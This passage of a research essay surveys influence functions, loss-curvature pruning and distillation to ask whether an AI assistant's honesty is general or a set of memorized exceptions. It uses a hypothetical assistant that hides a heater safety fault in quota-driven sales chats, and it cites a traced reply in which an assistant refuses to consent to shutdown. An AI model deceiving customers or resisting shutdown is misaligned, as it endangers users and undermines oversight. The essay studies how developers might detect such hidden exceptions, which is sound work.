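Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made this calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one reply they traced, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene with a lonely spaceship computer named Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

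To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers also had the model complete six famous passages, and the top results always contained the passage itself. They found no such match for the assistant's ordinary replies, and no single example accounted for any of them. This is good evidence that the assistant doesn't look up whole replies from a stored table, although Grosse and colleagues note that they could have missed subtler memorization.

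A reply can depend on many examples and still reflect narrow learning. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Sentences that put the office before the name helped. Sentences that put the name first helped no more than they did with the office left out. By this measure, the model would have learned to get from the office to the name, but not from the name to the office.

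### Whether the same examples serve many replies

Ruis and colleagues compared how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same training data, answered factual and mathematical questions. They scored five million training documents for their influence on the answers to 40 questions of each type. A document that helped with one slope calculation usually also helped with others that used different numbers. For the factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each one.

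The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never contained the answer to the mathematical questions, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. Many of the top documents for slope questions instead contained a formula or code for finding a slope.

This comparison could be adapted to honesty. If the assistant's honesty in customer support chats and in sales chats depends on the same training replies, one policy probably covers both. If it depends on a separate set of replies for each kind of chat, the assistant may have two local rules that happen to agree so far.

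Such a result depends on the accuracy of the influence scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested these scores by training small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. It selected the test cases that only the model with the full data got right, and checked whether influence functions identified the sentences responsible. For one pattern, up to 86% of the sentences ranked in the top ten contained it. For another, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", 30% did, and for facts at most 35% did.

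Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct and "the boy hurt herself" is not. A low share of exact matches can therefore mean either that the model generalized or that the method failed. A plain keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed that ambiguity by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they identified the 60,000 most influential training sentences that did not contain the pattern, trained new models without them, and tested those models on fresh examples. For all 15 patterns and all five starting models, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing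 the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points. The models had therefore learned each pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it, which no table of memorized cases could explain.

A developer could run a similar experiment on conduct by removing every sales chat from the post-training data, retraining the assistant and testing it in sales chats. If it is honest there, it must have learned that honesty from other data. But the retrained assistant would be a different model, so the original might not be honest in sales chats. If the removed chats had taught the original the quota exception, the developer could trace the exception to them by comparing the two assistants.

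### Influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues found that influence became more abstract as pretrained models grew from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. If larger models used their extra capacity to store more of their training text, the most influential examples should instead look more like the reply. The drop from 55% to 30% in the study by Ruis and colleagues is consistent with this finding, though 24 of the 40 factual questions were different for the two models. As Sindlinger and colleagues increased the training data, and partly also the model size, they saw more related sentences and fewer exact matches for reflexives, but the other patterns changed little.

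Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found more similarity across sizes. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low error on a given test usually did the same for the largest model. In image classifiers, the most helpful training pictures also overlapped considerably across sizes. These results are compatible with the trend because all the language models were smaller than the smallest one for which Grosse and colleagues showed examples, and because a dataset's overall effect is a much coarser measure than the influence of single passages. But they are a reason not to assume that influence becomes more abstract with every increase in size.

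Khaddaj and colleagues also measured how well influence scores predicted the results of training on part of the data. On the larger of their image datasets, the correlation was at most about 0.21, partly because training is somewhat random. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that relying on one type of tracing method can give an incomplete picture.

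For questions about conduct, the biggest gap in this evidence is post-training. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, where training text far exceeds capacity. They expect fine-tuning to be harder to analyze because the model has many more parameters than the data require. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples, and which one training produces depends on biases that influence functions do not model. Influence functions are therefore least reliable when a model has spare capacity, which is also when the argument from capacity fails.

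### A right answer beneath a wrong one

Researchers can also look at the computation that produces a reply. In *Reason to Rote*, a small transformer trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers, memorized those wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly. Early in training, it gave the right answers even to those problems, and it only later switched to the memorized ones.

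The researchers examined the trained network's intermediate steps with the logit lens, a method that converts the activity at an intermediate layer directly into a prediction. On the problems with wrong training answers, the third of the four layers gave the true first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the network was working toward the right answer before the last layer overwrote it. A language model with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on this task, showed the same sequence.

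The network stored the memorized answers as small changes to units it also used for ordinary addition. One unit was active for sums in certain ranges, including 7564, the true answer to 3536 + 4028. After memorization, its activity on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped the network output the memorized answer, 6108. Its response to other sums stayed broadly the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activity in such units, the network lost most of its memorized answers and still added new numbers correctly. The network also completed the true sum when given only the correct first digit.

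A similar test of the heater reply would check whether the assistant's middle layers represent the safety fault while its last layers produce "the heater is fine". If so, the assistant has information about the fault, and something in the sales chat changes its answer. That pattern would be much better evidence of an exception than the reply alone, which could also come from a lack of that information. But the researchers knew the right sum for every problem and which answers they had corrupted, while a developer would need to suspect the quota chats before knowing where to look. An assistant can also have a legitimate reason not to mention a fault it represents.

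The wrong sums shared no cue either, so the network had to store each one separately. A quota exception is itself a rule and might not appear as scattered disturbances in individual units.

### Weights that many inputs share

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses loss curvature to separate memorized from general behavior without needing the right answers. Loss curvature is how steeply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. It is high around a memorized example because a small change to the weights can ruin the recall. But the direction of high curvature differs for each memorized example. Averaging over many examples leaves those directions nearly flat, while directions that many inputs use stay curved.

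Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated this average on about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters. In three of its late layers, they kept the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edit also harmed other abilities, to very different degrees.

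| Task | Performance after the edit, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This error fits the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that models do arithmetic with many narrow heuristics. Merullo and colleagues caution that the fragile weights could instead contain a precise and sophisticated method.

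They also edited an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. Before the edit, the classifier gave 81.6% of the mislabeled images their wrong training label and 10.5% their true label. Afterwards, it gave 3.5% the wrong label and 66.5% the true one, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. Like the clock-arithmetic networks of Liu and Lu, the classifier had learned a general solution as well as the memorized errors, but here the researchers didn't need to know the solution's form.

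For an assistant, the corresponding test would be to remove the flat components and see whether it stays honest. If it didn't, its honesty would depend on narrowly used weights. But which weights count as narrowly used depends on the text that goes into the average. If that text contains few situations in which a lie would be tempting, the weights for resisting the temptation could look flat even if they implement a general rule. The effect on facts depended mostly on how often they occur. Accuracy on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest, fell by 78%, even though the model stores both as facts.

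The same dependence could make the method useful for finding exceptions. If the text contains no quota chats, the edit is likely to remove the weights behind any exception for them. An assistant that becomes more honest in quota chats after the edit probably had such an exception.

### What survives when a model shrinks

Merullo and colleagues' edit is a form of pruning, or removing the parts of a network that seem to matter least. A cruder version, which ranks components by their size in the weights and needs no data, suppressed memorized text almost as well. In these experiments, recitation degraded first, then exact calculation and recall of rare facts, while reasoning from information in the prompt survived. Grammar and general fluency also suffered somewhat, since the edited model predicted ordinary text less well.

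An assistant that fails an honesty test after pruning may therefore be as honest as before. If it no longer remembers which heater model has the fault, it can give a customer false information even though its policy on honesty hasn't changed. A fair test would put the facts in the prompt, as the tasks with a supplied text did, and compare the pruned assistant with the original on both honesty and ordinary competence.

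Merullo and colleagues also compared their curvature edit with an earlier method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The earlier method cut recitation to 6% on new passages from the same source as its examples, but the model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations. After the curvature edit, the model recited 16% of those quotations. A developer who tested the earlier method only on passages like its examples would have thought that it removed recitation in general.

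Distilling the assistant into a smaller model may not be a clean way to remove a table of memorized cases, because the smaller model learns only from the replies that developers choose. If those replies include no quota chats, the smaller model's honesty in such chats may come from its own pretraining. If they include many, it can store the exception in 20 or 30 bits. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation makes values more coherent. If they are right, honest behavior in the smaller model wouldn't show that the original is honest too.

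A more informative version would train the smaller model only on the assistant's support chats and then compare the two models in sales chats. If both behaved in the same unusual way there, that would suggest that one rule governs both settings. The two models should have different pretraining, because a model can pass traits to a copy of itself even when the training data is only lists of numbers.

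Even severe compression may leave room for the table of 10,000 situations. Cutting a trillion-parameter model to a thousandth of its size would leave about 3.6 billion bits of capacity, or 3,600 times what the table needs, though everything else the model knows would also have to fit in that space. Whether pruning removes the much shorter exception depends mainly on how often quota chats occur in the data that developers use to decide which weights to keep.
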